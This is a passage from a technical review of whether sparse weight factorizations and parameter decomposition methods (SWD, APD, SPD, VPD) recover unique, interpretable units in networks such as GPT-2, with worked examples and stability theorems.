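3. Unit 1 contributes equally to outputs 1 and 2 in row 2, so it does the same in the other rows. This gives 2 at entry (3, 2) and 3 at entry (4, 2). Unit 2 contributes 1 at entry (3, 2).
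4. Unit 3 contributes what is left, which is 6 − 2 − 1 = 3 at entry (3, 2) and 5 − 3 = 2 at entry (4, 2).

The write vectors are then (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 2), up to scale. Each value followed from earlier ones, so this pattern allows no others.

If the procedure reaches a contradiction, no factorization with this pattern gives W. We can also run it on the pattern alone, recording only which entries would become known. If this run fills every rectangle, every pair of factors whose nonzero entries occupy exactly the positions the pattern allows is unique within the pattern.

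If the procedure gets stuck, the values may or may not be unique. It gets stuck immediately on the two-unit example, because each unit starts with one known column and no two-by-two block has three known entries. But the values in that example are unique when the middle column is (5, 5). Zheng and colleagues acknowledge a gap between their necessary and sufficient conditions. They also warn that small errors in W can grow as the procedure derives each value from earlier ones.

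### Butterfly patterns

When no two rectangles overlap, each nonzero entry of W belongs to one unit, so the procedure isn't needed. A companion paper, *Efficient Identification of Butterfly Sparse Matrix Factorizations* (Zheng, Riccietti and Gribonval, 2021), proves that for a fixed pattern, every non-degenerate pair of factors is unique exactly when the pattern's rectangles don't overlap. A pattern with overlaps can still have some unique pairs, as the three-unit example shows.

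A dense matrix can have non-overlapping rectangles. The 4-by-4 Hadamard matrix has rows (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1), and we can factor it into these units:

| Unit | Read vector | Write vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (1, −1, 0, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 0, −1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0, −1) | (0, 0, 1, −1) |

Each unit covers four entries, and together they cover all 16 exactly once.

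This is the smallest interesting case of a butterfly factorization, the structure behind the fast Fourier transform. A butterfly factorization of an N-by-N matrix, where N is a power of two, has log₂N factors. Each factor has at most two nonzero entries in each row and column, at prescribed positions. Zheng and colleagues prove that any such factorization is unique up to scale, provided that the factors have no zero rows or columns where they meet. The result covers the Hadamard matrices and, after a standard reordering of the columns, the Fourier matrices. The proof splits the matrix into two factors, then splits those in turn, and at each split the rectangles don't overlap. The proof also gives an algorithm that recovers the factors in a number of operations proportional to N², about as many as it takes to multiply the dense matrix by one vector.

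The result depends on prescribing the positions of the nonzero entries. Exchanging the two factors of the 4-by-4 Hadamard matrix gives the same product, and each factor has two nonzero entries in every row and column, as before. But unit 1 now reads inputs 1 and 2 and writes to outputs 1 and 3. So if we limit only the number of nonzero entries in each row and column, the matrix has at least two factorizations with different units. By contrast, Zheng and colleagues report that the standard sparse factorization of the Fourier matrix meets their sufficient condition for the positions to be forced. They report the same for the type II cosine and sine transforms.

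A trained weight matrix is unlikely to have such a structure. Suppose we want 768 non-overlapping units for the output projection of a GPT-2 Small MLP block. The matrix has 2,359,296 entries, so each unit would cover a rectangle of 3,072 entries on average, for example 64 inputs by 48 outputs. The matrix would have to consist of 768 rank-one blocks. An analyst could impose this pattern and fit it as closely as possible, but the units would then depend heavily on the choice of blocks.

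### The difficulty of fitting a fixed pattern

Finding the best values for a fixed pattern can itself be hard. Le, Riccietti and Gribonval (2021) study this problem in *Spurious Valleys, NP-hardness, and Tractability of Sparse Matrix Factorization With Fixed Support*, partly because it often arises partway through a solver's run. They ran a standard alternating method on 100-by-100 factors with at most 1,000 nonzero entries each. The positions of the nonzero entries eventually stopped changing, and after that the method only adjusted their values.

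When the rectangles don't overlap, the best fit is the best rank-one approximation of each block, which is easy to compute with an SVD. This fit is unique up to scale if the largest singular value of each block is larger than the next one, even when the pattern cannot reproduce W exactly.

For arbitrary patterns, Le and colleagues prove the problem is NP-hard. They start from a known hard problem, fitting a rank-one matrix to some entries of a given matrix and ignoring the others. For each output, they add a unit that writes only to that output and reads only the inputs whose entries for that output can be ignored. These units can match the ignored entries exactly, so one further unit with no prescribed zeros has to fit the rest.

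The result has limited practical importance because it applies only to extremely accurate solutions. For a 3,072-by-768 matrix with entries between 0 and 1, the squared error would have to be within about 10⁻⁴⁸ of the best possible. Le and colleagues leave open whether the problem is easy at a more realistic accuracy. The result is also about finding the best values, so it does not show that checking whether a given factorization is unique is hard.

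Local optima matter more in practice. Suppose unit 1 may read both inputs and write to both outputs, while unit 2 may only read input 2 and write to output 2. The matrix [[1, 0], [0, 2]] has an exact factorization with this pattern, in which unit 1 produces the 1 and unit 2 produces the 2. But if a solver reaches a point where unit 1 produces the 2 and unit 2 produces nothing, no small change reduces the error. Le and colleagues prove that, for some matrices, such local optima exist whenever the pattern contains a two-by-two block in which two or more units share one entry and the other three entries belong to only one of those units. Patterns in which no units share an entry have no such local optima.

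With the same pattern, some matrices have no best fit at all. For any small ε > 0, we can approximate [[0, 1], [1, 0]] by

[[ε, 1], [1, 0]] = [[1, 0], [1/ε, 1]] · [[ε, 1], [0, −1/ε]].

The error shrinks with ε but never reaches zero, while the two units contribute 1/ε and −1/ε to the bottom right entry. Very large contributions that cancel are therefore a warning sign in a fitted factorization, because the individual units may still be changing a lot even though their sum has almost stopped changing.

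### Applying the checks to SWD's units

The rectangles of SWD's units for the GPT-2 output projection overlap heavily. The last column of the table assumes that the supports are random.

| Sparsity | Share of coordinates per unit | Units covering each entry, on average | Entries covered by exactly one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 84 | practically none |
| 75% | 20% | 36 | practically none |
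| 87.5% | 10% | 12 | about 160 of 2.4 million |

The completion procedure therefore has no starting entries at 50% or 75%. At 87.5%, it has only about 160 for 768 units. Filling in a single 192 by 192 rectangle without using information from other units requires at least 383 known entries. Real supports are less even than random ones, but they would have to be very uneven to change this. The sufficient condition for forced positions also fails, because it doesn't allow any overlap.

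The necessary conditions are easy to check but rule out little. If all 768 read vectors are linearly independent, so is every subset of them, and the same holds for the write vectors. Two rank computations are then enough to show that both conditions hold. The 1,536 units that Yan and colleagues fitted to an input projection have read vectors with only 768 entries, so these vectors cannot all be independent and we have to check each output separately. The condition fails at any output that receives from more than 768 units.

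When the 768 read vectors are linearly independent, and so are the 768 write vectors, a different test can prove that the pattern of zeros determines the values up to scale. In that case, every rival pair of factors has the form AM and M⁻¹B for some invertible matrix M. If the rival has the same pattern, column i of AM must be zero at every input that unit i does not read. Column i of A is also zero in those rows, so the other 767 columns of A, weighted by the off-diagonal entries in column i of M, must sum to zero there. If those 767 columns are linearly independent when restricted to these rows, the off-diagonal entries must all be zero. If this holds for every unit, M is diagonal and can only rescale the units.

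For an average unit at 75% sparsity, the test checks the rank of a matrix with 2,496 rows, one for each input the unit does not read, and 767 columns, one for each other unit. Repeating it for all 768 units takes about two trillion arithmetic operations, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes. The corresponding test on the write side cannot succeed, because an average unit leaves only 576 outputs unwritten, fewer than the 767 other units.

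A 768-by-768 matrix is harder to check. If each unit reads and writes 30% of the coordinates, it leaves about 538 unused on each side, so neither test can succeed alone. We can combine the zeros of both factors by looking for small changes M = I + εN. To first order, AN must be zero wherever A is required to be zero, and NB wherever B is. This gives about 826,000 linear equations for the 589,056 off-diagonal entries of N. If the only solution is for those entries to be zero, the factorization does not belong to a continuous family with the same pattern, though a very different factorization with that pattern could still exist.

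None of these tests rules out a rival with zeros in other positions. The best available tool for that is the earlier condition on how many new inputs each group of other units reads, which covers both positions and values for rivals within A's budget. A factorization that narrowly fails this condition can still pass the rank test. Its values are then unique for its pattern of zeros, but another pattern might work equally well.

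## Allowing for approximation error and imperfect solvers

The exact theorems apply to the product AB, but a circuit claim is usually about the original matrix W. Another pair of factors with different units might approximate W just as well, and the solver may also have missed the best approximation.

### Why a dense matrix has no exact sparse factorization

If the positions of the K nonzero entries in A and B are fixed, their values give K free parameters. Multiplying a unit's entries in A by a nonzero constant and dividing its entries in B by the same constant leaves the product unchanged, so each unit in use removes one free parameter. With m units in use, the set of products with this pattern has dimension at most K − m.

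The output projection of a GPT-2 Small MLP block has 3,072 × 768 = 2,359,296 entries. A typical matrix of this shape has rank 768 and needs at least 768 units, so an exact factorization needs at least 2,359,296 + 768 = 2,360,064 nonzero entries. With fewer, the products that share any one pattern of nonzero positions have zero volume in the space of all matrices. Since there are finitely many patterns, all these products together also have zero volume, and a matrix drawn from a continuous distribution has probability zero of being one of them. SWD's budget at 75% sparsity is 589,824 nonzero entries, about a quarter of what is needed. Although a trained matrix is not a random draw, nothing in training pushes it towards that zero-volume set.

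Raising the budget until an exact factorization exists does not make the units unique. The trivial factorization W·I has exactly 2,360,064 nonzero entries, and so does the LU factorization, in which A is zero above its diagonal and B below its diagonal. Le and colleagues note that every square matrix whose leading principal minors are nonzero has an LU factorization. This covers almost all square matrices, and the same holds for tall ones. In W·I, unit 1 writes to a single output, but in the LU factorization it reads every input and writes to every output. Reordering the outputs before factoring gives still more solutions. A typical dense matrix therefore has many equally sparse factorizations at the smallest budget that allows an exact fit.

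### What errors of 36.6% and 41.5% mean

At 75% sparsity, Yan and colleagues measured errors of 36.6% of ‖W‖ without data and 41.5% with calibration text. The squared errors are 13% and 17% of the total squared weight. The dimension count shows only that the error can't be zero, not how much of the 36.6% is unavoidable and how much a better solver could remove.

These errors also don't show that W is closer to a sparse product than a matrix without structure would be. If we keep the largest quarter of the entries in a random Gaussian matrix and set the rest to zero, the error is 53%. Two sparse factors with the same number of nonzero entries should give a lower error, even on a random matrix. A useful control would be to shuffle the entries of W, factor the shuffled matrix with the same budget, and compare the errors.

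The error also affects individual connections. SWD keeps the largest entries of each factor, so some entries just above the cutoff could be swapped with entries just below it while barely changing the approximation error. So a unit could have nearly the same read vector in every good approximation, even though some of its weakest inputs differ from one to another.

### The stability theorem of Garfinkle and Hillar

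Garfinkle and Hillar prove that when the error is small enough, the units can change by at most a constant multiple of it. In the notation used here, their theorem starts from a pair AB with k-sparse codes and a collection of supports of k units each. As in their count of rows, every unit belongs to the same number r of supports, no two units belong to exactly the same supports, and more than (k − 1)·C(m,k) rows of A lie within each support. Any k of the rows within a support must be linearly independent, and so must the write vectors of all the units in any two supports.

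Suppose another pair with m units and k-sparse codes has a product that differs from AB by at most ε in every row. If ε is less than L₂/C₁, its write vectors can be reordered and rescaled so that each is within C₁ε of the corresponding original. L₂ measures how far the two most nearly parallel write vectors are from being parallel. For vectors of length one whose largest absolute cosine is μ, it equals √((1 − μ)/2), which is at most 0.71.

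The proof follows the pigeonhole argument from the exact case while keeping track of the error. If the k rows that identify a span are close to dependent, a small error in them can tilt the span by a large angle. The proof then intersects spans to isolate single write vectors, which magnifies the error again if the spans meet at small angles. C₁ combines both effects and contains a factor of r + 1.

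There is a similar bound for the codes. If the write vectors also satisfy the spark condition and ε is below L₂ₖ/C₁, where L₂ₖ is the same kind of constant for sets of 2k write vectors, the total absolute change in a code c is at most

ε(1 + C₁‖c‖₁)/(L₂ₖ − C₁ε),

where ‖c‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Longer codes can therefore move further.

If the rival has m′ units, more than the original m, the theorem still guarantees that at least m − (r − 1)(m′ − m) of the original write vectors reappear, provided that m′(r − 1) < mr. With 768 original units and 778 in the rival, at least 758 write vectors reappear when r = 2, but the guarantee falls to 618 when r = 16. A rival with fewer than m units can't come within the tolerated error.

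Garfinkle and Hillar also give a smaller collection of supports than the runs of neighbouring units on a circle. They arrange the units in a square grid and use only its rows and columns. With 784 units, this gives 56 supports of 28 units each, and r = 2. The write vectors don't need to satisfy the full spark condition, because the theorem uses only combinations of units drawn from two of the chosen supports.

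A second theorem is closer to SWD's total budget. It covers rivals that minimize the total number of nonzero code entries, so some of their codes may have more than k nonzero entries. The second theorem requires more rows than the first. With 768 units arranged in a circle and k = 2, it needs about 1.1 billion instead of 230 million.

### Nearly parallel write vectors

A layer with four inputs, two outputs and two units shows the effect of L₂. Suppose each input feeds one unit, and the write vectors are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1).

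| Input | Row of W | Row of W′ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (1, 0.1) |
| 3 | (1, 0.1) | (1, 0) |
| 4 | (1, 0.1) | (1, 0.1) |

Both matrices have an essentially unique factorization with 1-sparse codes. In W, one unit reads inputs 1 and 2 and the other reads inputs 3 and 4, while in W′ one unit reads inputs 1 and 3 and the other reads inputs 2 and 4. Yet the difference between W and W′ is only 7% of the norm of W. With write vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same regrouping would change the matrix by 100% of its norm.

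Now suppose the trained matrix lies halfway between them, so that inputs 2 and 3 both have the row (1, 0.05). Each factorization then has an error of 3.5%, and both have the same number of nonzero entries. An analyst who finds one of them has no reason to prefer its grouping of the inputs over the other's.

The cosine between these write vectors is 0.995, so L₂ is 0.05, compared with 0.71 for perpendicular vectors. This wouldn't matter if the fit were exact and B were invertible, but once there is an error, the closest pair of write vectors limits what the theorem can guarantee for every unit.

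### Whether the theorem can cover SWD's error

Even with ideal write vectors and ideal codes, the theorem tolerates only small errors. Garfinkle and Hillar's formulas for the constants imply that, for k of at least 2, ε must be below

(length of the shortest row used) / ((r + 1)√(2k)).

Here r is at least 2, because a unit that belonged to only one support would share it with k − 1 others. For k = 1, the proof gives a looser limit of 0.71 times the length of the shortest row. Two approximations of W can also err in opposite directions, so if each is within η of W in every row, their products may differ by 2η. The tolerated distance from W is therefore half of ε.

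| Units per code, k | Upper limit on ε | Upper limit on the distance from W |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 35% |
| 2 | 17% | 8.3% |
| 16 | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| 144 | 2.0% | 1.0% |

The percentages are shares of the shortest row's length. SWD's average code at 75% sparsity uses 144 units, and its errors of 36.6% and 41.5% are about 40 times the limit for k = 144. Even the limit for k = 1 is slightly too low to allow these errors. Some rows may fit much better than average, but the matrix already has far too few rows for the theorem, and keeping only the rows that fit well would leave even fewer.

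Measuring the error in the layer's outputs instead of its weights might give a smaller figure, since calibration concentrates on the inputs that occur. But the theorem bounds the error in each row of W, and an output error mixes the rows. The transposed reading avoids this mixing because weighting the inputs changes only the read vectors, which are the atoms in that reading, and leaves the codes in B sparse. However, it has only 768 samples for 768 units, so W·I always fits exactly.

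Missing the limit doesn't prove that SWD's units are unstable, because Garfinkle and Hillar allow for the worst possible error. They suggest that typical noise may do much less harm, especially in high dimensions. That may not apply here, because W − AB is the part of W that the chosen units don't capture, rather than independent noise, and another decomposition might capture it with different units.

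An error this large can hide the loss of many units, as an adaptation of one of the paper's examples shows. Let W be the 768-by-768 identity matrix, with the factorization I·I. Replace units 1 and 2 with a single unit that reads inputs 1 and 2 and writes ½ to each of outputs 1 and 2. The number of nonzero entries stays the same, and the squared error rises by 1. An error of 36.6% corresponds to a squared error of 103, so we can merge 102 separate pairs and lose 204 of the 768 original units. This happens even though the original factorization is very well behaved, with perpendicular write vectors and one nonzero entry in each code.

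Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that their approximate factors are identifiable, and that the units may depend on the objective, the calibration data, the starting point and the budget.

### Different optima and failed searches

When two fits have different units, the optimum may not be unique, or the solver may have failed to reach it. If the fits have different errors, the one with the larger error is not optimal, so the disagreement doesn't show that the optimum is non-unique. Equal errors don't show this either, since both fits may have stopped before reaching the optimum.

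A test with a known answer can separate the two explanations. One can multiply the fitted factors to get AB, then run the solver on AB with the same budget and without access to the factors. The smallest possible error is now zero.

| Error | Units | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Same as before | The solver can find these units when the fit is exact |
| Zero | Different | AB has at least two factorizations within the budget |
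| Above zero | Any | The solver missed the optimum |

This tests AB, not W, so it can't rule out a different approximation of W. But if a solver fails here, there is little reason to think it found the best approximation of W.

Limiting the number of nonzero entries makes the search difficult. Without a limit, every local minimum of the two-factor problem is also a global minimum, as Le and colleagues recount from earlier work. With a limit, almost any pattern of zeros can produce a local minimum. Suppose a pair of factors has as many nonzero entries as the limit allows, with the best values for its pattern. A small enough change can't turn a nonzero entry into zero, so it can't add a new one without exceeding the limit. The pattern therefore stays the same, and no small allowed change can reduce the error. So even a proof that SWD's solver had reached a local minimum would not show whether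 it had chosen the right connections.

### Local minima with an ℓ1 penalty

Local minima are more informative under an ℓ1 penalty. *Dictionary Identification* (Gribonval and Schnass, 2009) studies the problem of minimizing the total absolute size of the codes over exact factorizations with write vectors of length one. It proves local identifiability, which means that the original write vectors are a local minimum, so a solver that starts close enough will find them. The proof covers codes with random supports and Gaussian values and write vectors that form a basis with low enough coherence, and it requires on the order of m·log m rows. The paper does not prove uniqueness, which would mean that every local minimum is the original one, up to order and sign, so the starting point wouldn't matter.

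For two units i and j, we can work out the condition by adding a small multiple t of aᵢ to aⱼ and subtracting t times bⱼ from bᵢ. The product stays the same. The change creates new nonzero entries in aⱼ at every input that unit i reads and unit j doesn't. At the inputs both units read, it makes some entries of aⱼ larger and others smaller. Scaling bᵢ back to length one also changes aᵢ by an amount that depends on c, the cosine between bᵢ and bⱼ. The total can't fall for small t of either sign if

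|Σ sign(Aₚⱼ)Aₚᵢ − c‖aᵢ‖₁| ≤ Σ′ |Aₚᵢ|,

where Σ runs over the inputs that unit j reads and Σ′ over those it doesn't.

Two average SWD units at 75% sparsity each read 576 neurons. If their supports are random, the other unit doesn't read 468 of these. If the weights also have similar sizes and random signs, the terms in the first sum nearly cancel, and the condition becomes roughly 576|c| ≤ 468, or |c| ≤ 0.81. This bound is one minus the share of neurons that each unit reads. Gribonval and Schnass found the same rule in simulations with two atoms in two dimensions. When the share p of nonzero code entries was small, errors were rare if μ was below 1 − p. With 768 units, combinations of many units must also fail to reduce the total, which requires much lower cosines.

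In two dimensions, the simulations usually found no local minima other than the original factors, which suggests uniqueness but doesn't prove it for larger matrices. *On the Local Correctness of L^1 Minimization for Dictionary Learning* (2011) extends the local result to dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions.

These results apply to weights as well as activations, because the samples can be the rows of any matrix. But SWD's objective counts nonzero entries and allows an approximation error, so the results don't apply to it directly. An analyst can still compute the condition for every pair of units in AB, but passing it guarantees that a pair is stable only under the ℓ1 penalty.

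### Spurious minima in theories of activations

Most recent theory concerns sparse autoencoders and related methods, which learn features by reconstructing a network's activations from a few active features at a time. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows that such methods can reach zero reconstruction error without recovering any of the true features, because the data cannot fully constrain a model with more learned features than true ones.

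The paper also studies partial minima, where changing either layer alone can't reduce the error. In its example with two true features and two learned ones, the first learned feature responds to both true features and outputs their average, while the second never activates. The paper proves that any achievable grouping of true features under learned ones gives a partial minimum with a positive error if at least one group contains two or more true features.

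This example carries over to weights. Let W be the 2-by-2 identity, with a budget of four nonzero entries. Suppose unit 1 reads both inputs and writes ½ to both outputs, and unit 2 has no connections. The squared error is 1, although I·I fits exactly with the same budget. A solver that alternates between A and B can't bring unit 2 into use, because changing its read vector has no effect while its write vector is zero, and vice versa. Small changes to both factors at once don't help either, because unit 1's four entries stay nonzero and use the whole budget. The product therefore still has rank one, and no rank-one matrix approximates W with a squared error below 1.

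The general theory depends more on activations. Tang and colleagues simplify the error by assuming that each of n features is active at most 1/n of the time, so that on average no more than one is active at once, but in SWD an average input at 75% sparsity feeds 144 units. Their division into regions according to which features activate also has no direct counterpart, because a weight factorization has no activation function. But a simpler version holds exactly for weights. With the pattern of zeros fixed, the squared error is convex in A when B is fixed and in B when A is fixed.

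The paper tested recovery on synthetic activations with 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions, counting a cosine above 0.95 as a match. A sparse autoencoder that keeps only the k largest activations recovered 84.9% of the features, a transcoder recovered 23.6%, and an autoencoder with an ordinary ℓ1 penalty recovered none. Pulling some learned features towards known ones raised recovery to 87.6% for the first autoencoder and 25.1% for the transcoder. This can't be done with trained weights, because their correct units aren't known. The paper's other remedy is to restart features that never activate, which lowered the final error of an autoencoder trained on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. It doesn't require knowing the correct features and would be easy to try on idle units, but SWD has very few of these, at least in GPT-2's MLP output projections.

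### Conditions that every optimal dictionary must meet

The theorems above that guarantee recovery require varied supports, random codes or very sparse features. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, drops such assumptions and derives conditions that any locally optimal dictionary must satisfy. The objective is the squared error plus an ℓ1 penalty, with nonnegative codes and unit-length atoms. The main condition relates the cosines between a feature's atom and the other atoms to the activity of the other features while that feature is off. If the other features still cover their full range of values while it is off, the condition holds whatever the cosines are.

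Sparse recovery fails for nested features. Suppose a "labrador" feature is active only when a "dog" feature is active. An optimal dictionary can't contain both unless their atoms are parallel. It may split "dog" into separate breeds, or keep a "dog" feature that stays off for labradors. The features then reflect the sparsity penalty, even if the network represents the hierarchy.

Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of features in a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2 Small and found no violations of the condition on the kind of text used in training, but did find violations on French and German text and on code. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so meeting it does not show that a dictionary is optimal or unique.

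SWD has signed weights, no ℓ1 penalty and no bias term, so this condition doesn't apply to it as stated. But the result about nested features carries over to signed weights under an ℓ1 penalty. If unit j reads every input that unit i reads, the right side of the inequality for i and j is zero, so the inequality holds only if the left side is exactly zero too, which would be a coincidence.

An ℓ1 penalty can break a tie between equally sparse factorizations, but the result depends on which factor we penalize. For example, the sparsest factorizations of the matrix W with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) are W·I and I·W. In W·I, unit 1 reads input 1 and unit 2 reads both inputs, while in I·W each unit reads one input. With the write vectors scaled to length one, the absolute values of the codes sum to 3 in W·I and to √2 + 1, or about 2.41, in I·W, so an ℓ1 penalty on the codes selects I·W. If we instead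 penalize B and scale the read vectors to length one, the penalty selects W·I.

Dorrell's result about very large dictionaries also applies to weights. As the number of features grows, an optimal dictionary can end up with one atom for each data point. For weights, this is the trivial factorization I·W, with one unit per input. When the write vectors have length one, the triangle inequality implies that the ℓ1 norm of a row's code is at least the row's length. I·W achieves equality for every row, so it minimizes the ℓ1 penalty among exact factorizations. An analyst who switches from counting nonzero entries to an ℓ1 penalty on A should therefore keep m well below the number of inputs, or penalize the write vectors as well.

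## Using the network's activations to narrow the choice of units

The matrix W with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) has two equally sparse factorizations, W·I and I·W. Which one has the lower ℓ1 penalty depends on which factor is penalized. The layer's inputs give a better reason to choose between them. For an input (h₁, h₂), the units of I·W have activations h₁ and h₂, while those of W·I have activations h₁ and h₁ + h₂. A unit with zero activation contributes nothing, so the number of units in use depends on the input.

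| Input | Units in use in I·W | Units in use in W·I |
|---|---|---|
| (x, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| (0, x) | 1 | 1 |
| (x, −x) | 2 | 1 |

I·W uses fewer units on average if the layer receives only inputs like (x, 0) and (0, x), while W·I uses fewer if it receives only inputs like (x, −x) and (0, x). But if h₁ and h₂ vary independently and are rarely zero, both factorizations nearly always use two units, and so does almost every mixture of those units.

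Activations also ease the shortage of samples. Each output of the layer combines the same write vectors as the rows of W, so an output with few nonzero activations zᵢ is another sparse coding sample, and more text gives more samples. For 768 units and 2-sparse codes, Hillar and Sommer's count is 883,584 samples. This is far more than the number of rows in W, but a modest amount of text would provide them. In a trained network, however, activations are rarely exactly zero, so the methods below test whether removing a unit changes the network's output.

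### Parameter decomposition

The first of these methods was Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), which *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) tested on small artificial networks. APD treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and writes it as a sum of parameter components, each with as many entries as the full vector. The components should add up to the original weights, each input should need only a few of them, and each component should be simple, meaning that it spans few layers and has low-rank matrices. For each batch of inputs, APD uses gradients to estimate how strongly each component affects the output. It then runs the network with only the highest-scoring components and trains them to reproduce the original output.

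APD needs a lot of memory because every component is as large as the network. Its results also depend heavily on how many components it keeps, which nobody knows in advance for a real model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed both problems with a method called SPD. SPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one matrices aᵢbᵢ, which are units in the same sense as SWD's. There can be more units than the rank of W, and their vectors need not contain any zeros.

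SPD trains a small auxiliary network to estimate each unit's causal importance gᵢ on each input, from 0 for a unit that can go to 1 for a unit that must stay. It then replaces W with

r₁a₁b₁ + r₂a₂b₂ + … + rₘaₘbₘ,

where each rᵢ is a random number between gᵢ and 1. The training loss penalizes changes in the network's output, large importances, and any difference between W and the plain sum of the units.

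The random numbers ensure that the unimportant units can be removed in any combination, not just all together. If two units cancel each other's effects on some input, removing both changes nothing but removing only one changes the output, so both count as important. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes what could go wrong without this requirement. One could invent a separate unit for every training input, each giving the right output on that input alone, and add a last unit that makes the sum equal the original weights. Each input would then need only one unit, and removing all the others together would leave the output correct, but the units would form a lookup table unrelated to how the network works.

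Random removals are unlikely to include the combination that changes the output most, so Adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), the method of the 2026 paper, also uses gradients to search for it. VPD treats the error W − AB as an extra piece with importance zero, so the search can also remove all or part of the error.

VPD adds a penalty on units that many inputs need. Suppose two units have the same write vector b, and no input needs both. Their sum a₁b + a₂b = (a₁ + a₂)b is also a rank-one matrix, so merging them leaves the number of units per input unchanged. The penalty grows slightly faster than the number of inputs that need a unit, so two specialized units incur a smaller total penalty than one merged unit. A limit on nonzero entries, such as SWD's, instead favours the merged unit when a₁ and a₂ have no inputs in common, because merging removes one copy of b.

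Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 units, of which about 10,000 remained in use after training. The model needed an average of 205 of these per token, or about nine per matrix. The original model's loss was 2.71. Replacing the weights with all the units, without the error term, raised it to 2.72. Keeping only the units with nonzero importance on each token raised it to 2.94, a loss the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

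Not every combination of units can be removed without changing the network's predictions. With 20 steps of adversarial search, the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions was 0.83, but with 320 steps it was 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues think complete robustness may be too much to require, since an adversary can add up many tiny effects of practically unused units. But they do not know how much robustness is enough, and they expect that better methods could achieve considerably more. The condition meant to exclude spurious decompositions therefore holds only partly in the one language model they decomposed.

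### Sparse entries and sparse use

SWD limits the number of nonzero entries, while parameter decomposition limits the number of units that each input needs. These limits exclude different alternatives.

| Change to the units | Limit on nonzero entries | Limit on units per input |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing units that different inputs need | Excluded if it adds too many entries | Usually excluded, because more inputs need the mixed units |
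| Mixing units that every input needs together | Excluded if it adds too many entries | Allowed |
| Rotating the residual stream | Can change which units are best | Leaves the best units the same, apart from the rotation |
| Changing read vectors in directions that no input uses | Excluded if it adds too many entries | Allowed if other units restore the sum |
| Reordering or rescaling | Allowed | Allowed |

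The third row shows a clear advantage of parameter decomposition. A rotation changes neither the activations nor the effect of removing a unit, so the analyst doesn't have to choose coordinates for counting zeros. The analyst still has to choose the text, and the units can depend on that choice just as SWD's units depend on the coordinates.

We could also combine the two limits, since many mixtures that one allows would violate the other. For example, a rotation among units that every input needs would usually make some of their zero entries nonzero. But a combined method would again depend on the coordinates, and the units with the sparsest entries may not be the ones that the fewest inputs need.

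### Tests on networks with known mechanisms

In small artificial networks, the units can be compared with a known answer. One such network, the toy model of superposition, takes five inputs, most of which are usually zero. Its first matrix compresses them into two hidden numbers, and its second matrix reconstructs them, followed by a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The first matrix has five rows and two columns, and its mechanisms should be five units that each read one input and write the corresponding row.

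This is the trivial factorization I·W, which earlier sections treated as something to exclude. It is the right answer here because each input coordinate is a separate feature that often occurs alone.

Bushnaq and colleagues found that SPD recovered these units with an average cosine of 1.000, both in this network and in one that compresses 40 inputs into 10 numbers. The write vectors were within about 1% of the correct lengths. APD had found similar directions, but its vectors were about 10% too short.

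A second network computes x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs using only 50 hidden neurons. Both methods found 100 pieces in the matrix leading into the neurons, one per input. For the matrix leading out, Braun and colleagues had reported 100 components using APD, roughly one per input, but SPD found 50 units that every input needs, which together form a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that APD's answer was wrong because it kept an unsuitable number of components. They also say they were originally unsure what the correct mechanisms of this matrix were, so the test had no independently known answer for it.

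The penalty on importance also affects the result. When it was too weak, several units of the first matrix responded to the same input. When it was too strong, SPD split the outgoing matrix into about one unit per input, much as APD had. Bushnaq and colleagues reject the strong setting because it pushes importances well below 1 and makes the network's outputs less accurate. In versions of this network with two or three layers, SPD found similar units, but the results depended on the random seed.

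### Linear maps with more features than dimensions

A third test inserts a 2-by-2 identity matrix between the two matrices of the toy model of superposition. Five features pass through this matrix, but SPD splits it into only two units. The two units always act together and add up to the identity, and any other pair with the same sum would work equally well.

Five units don't work because of the geometry. Suppose the features are row vectors f₁, …, f₅ of length one that point to the corners of a regular pentagon. The sum of the five matrices fᵢᵀfᵢ is 2.5 times the identity. If each unit reads one feature and writes it back, we have to multiply each unit by 0.4 to make the sum the identity. On the input f₁, unit 1 then contributes only 0.4f₁, and the other units have to supply the rest, so we can't remove them. If we instead leave each unit at full strength, we need a correction of −1.5 times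 the identity. This correction would have to be removable on every input, but it has a large effect whenever it is present.

One objection to parameter decomposition is that it cannot divide a linear map into features when there are more features than dimensions. It would leave the map as a single block, which doesn't tell an analyst which unit carries which feature. The objection could apply to many matrices in a transformer, because the output projection of an MLP adds its result directly to the residual stream with no ReLU or GELU in between.

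SPD's developers reply that if the network applies one linear map to all features, one component is the correct description, and dividing it by feature would add structure that the weights don't have. The units can be separate when a nonlinear function follows the matrix. After the toy model's last matrix, for example, the bias and ReLU can erase the small interference between features. The developers also expect networks that compute many things at once to use their output matrices mostly as a single map, because reading each result out separately would create a lot of noise.

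The results on the language model suggest that the objection is less serious in practice than the toy example implies. If the model's four MLP output matrices each acted as a single map of rank 768, every token would need all 3,072 of their units, but an average token needs only 205 units across all 24 matrices. One unit in the output matrix of the third layer's MLP matters mainly for predicting emoticons. Nonlinear functions in later layers may be enough to allow this matrix to be split into separate units, even though none immediately follows it.

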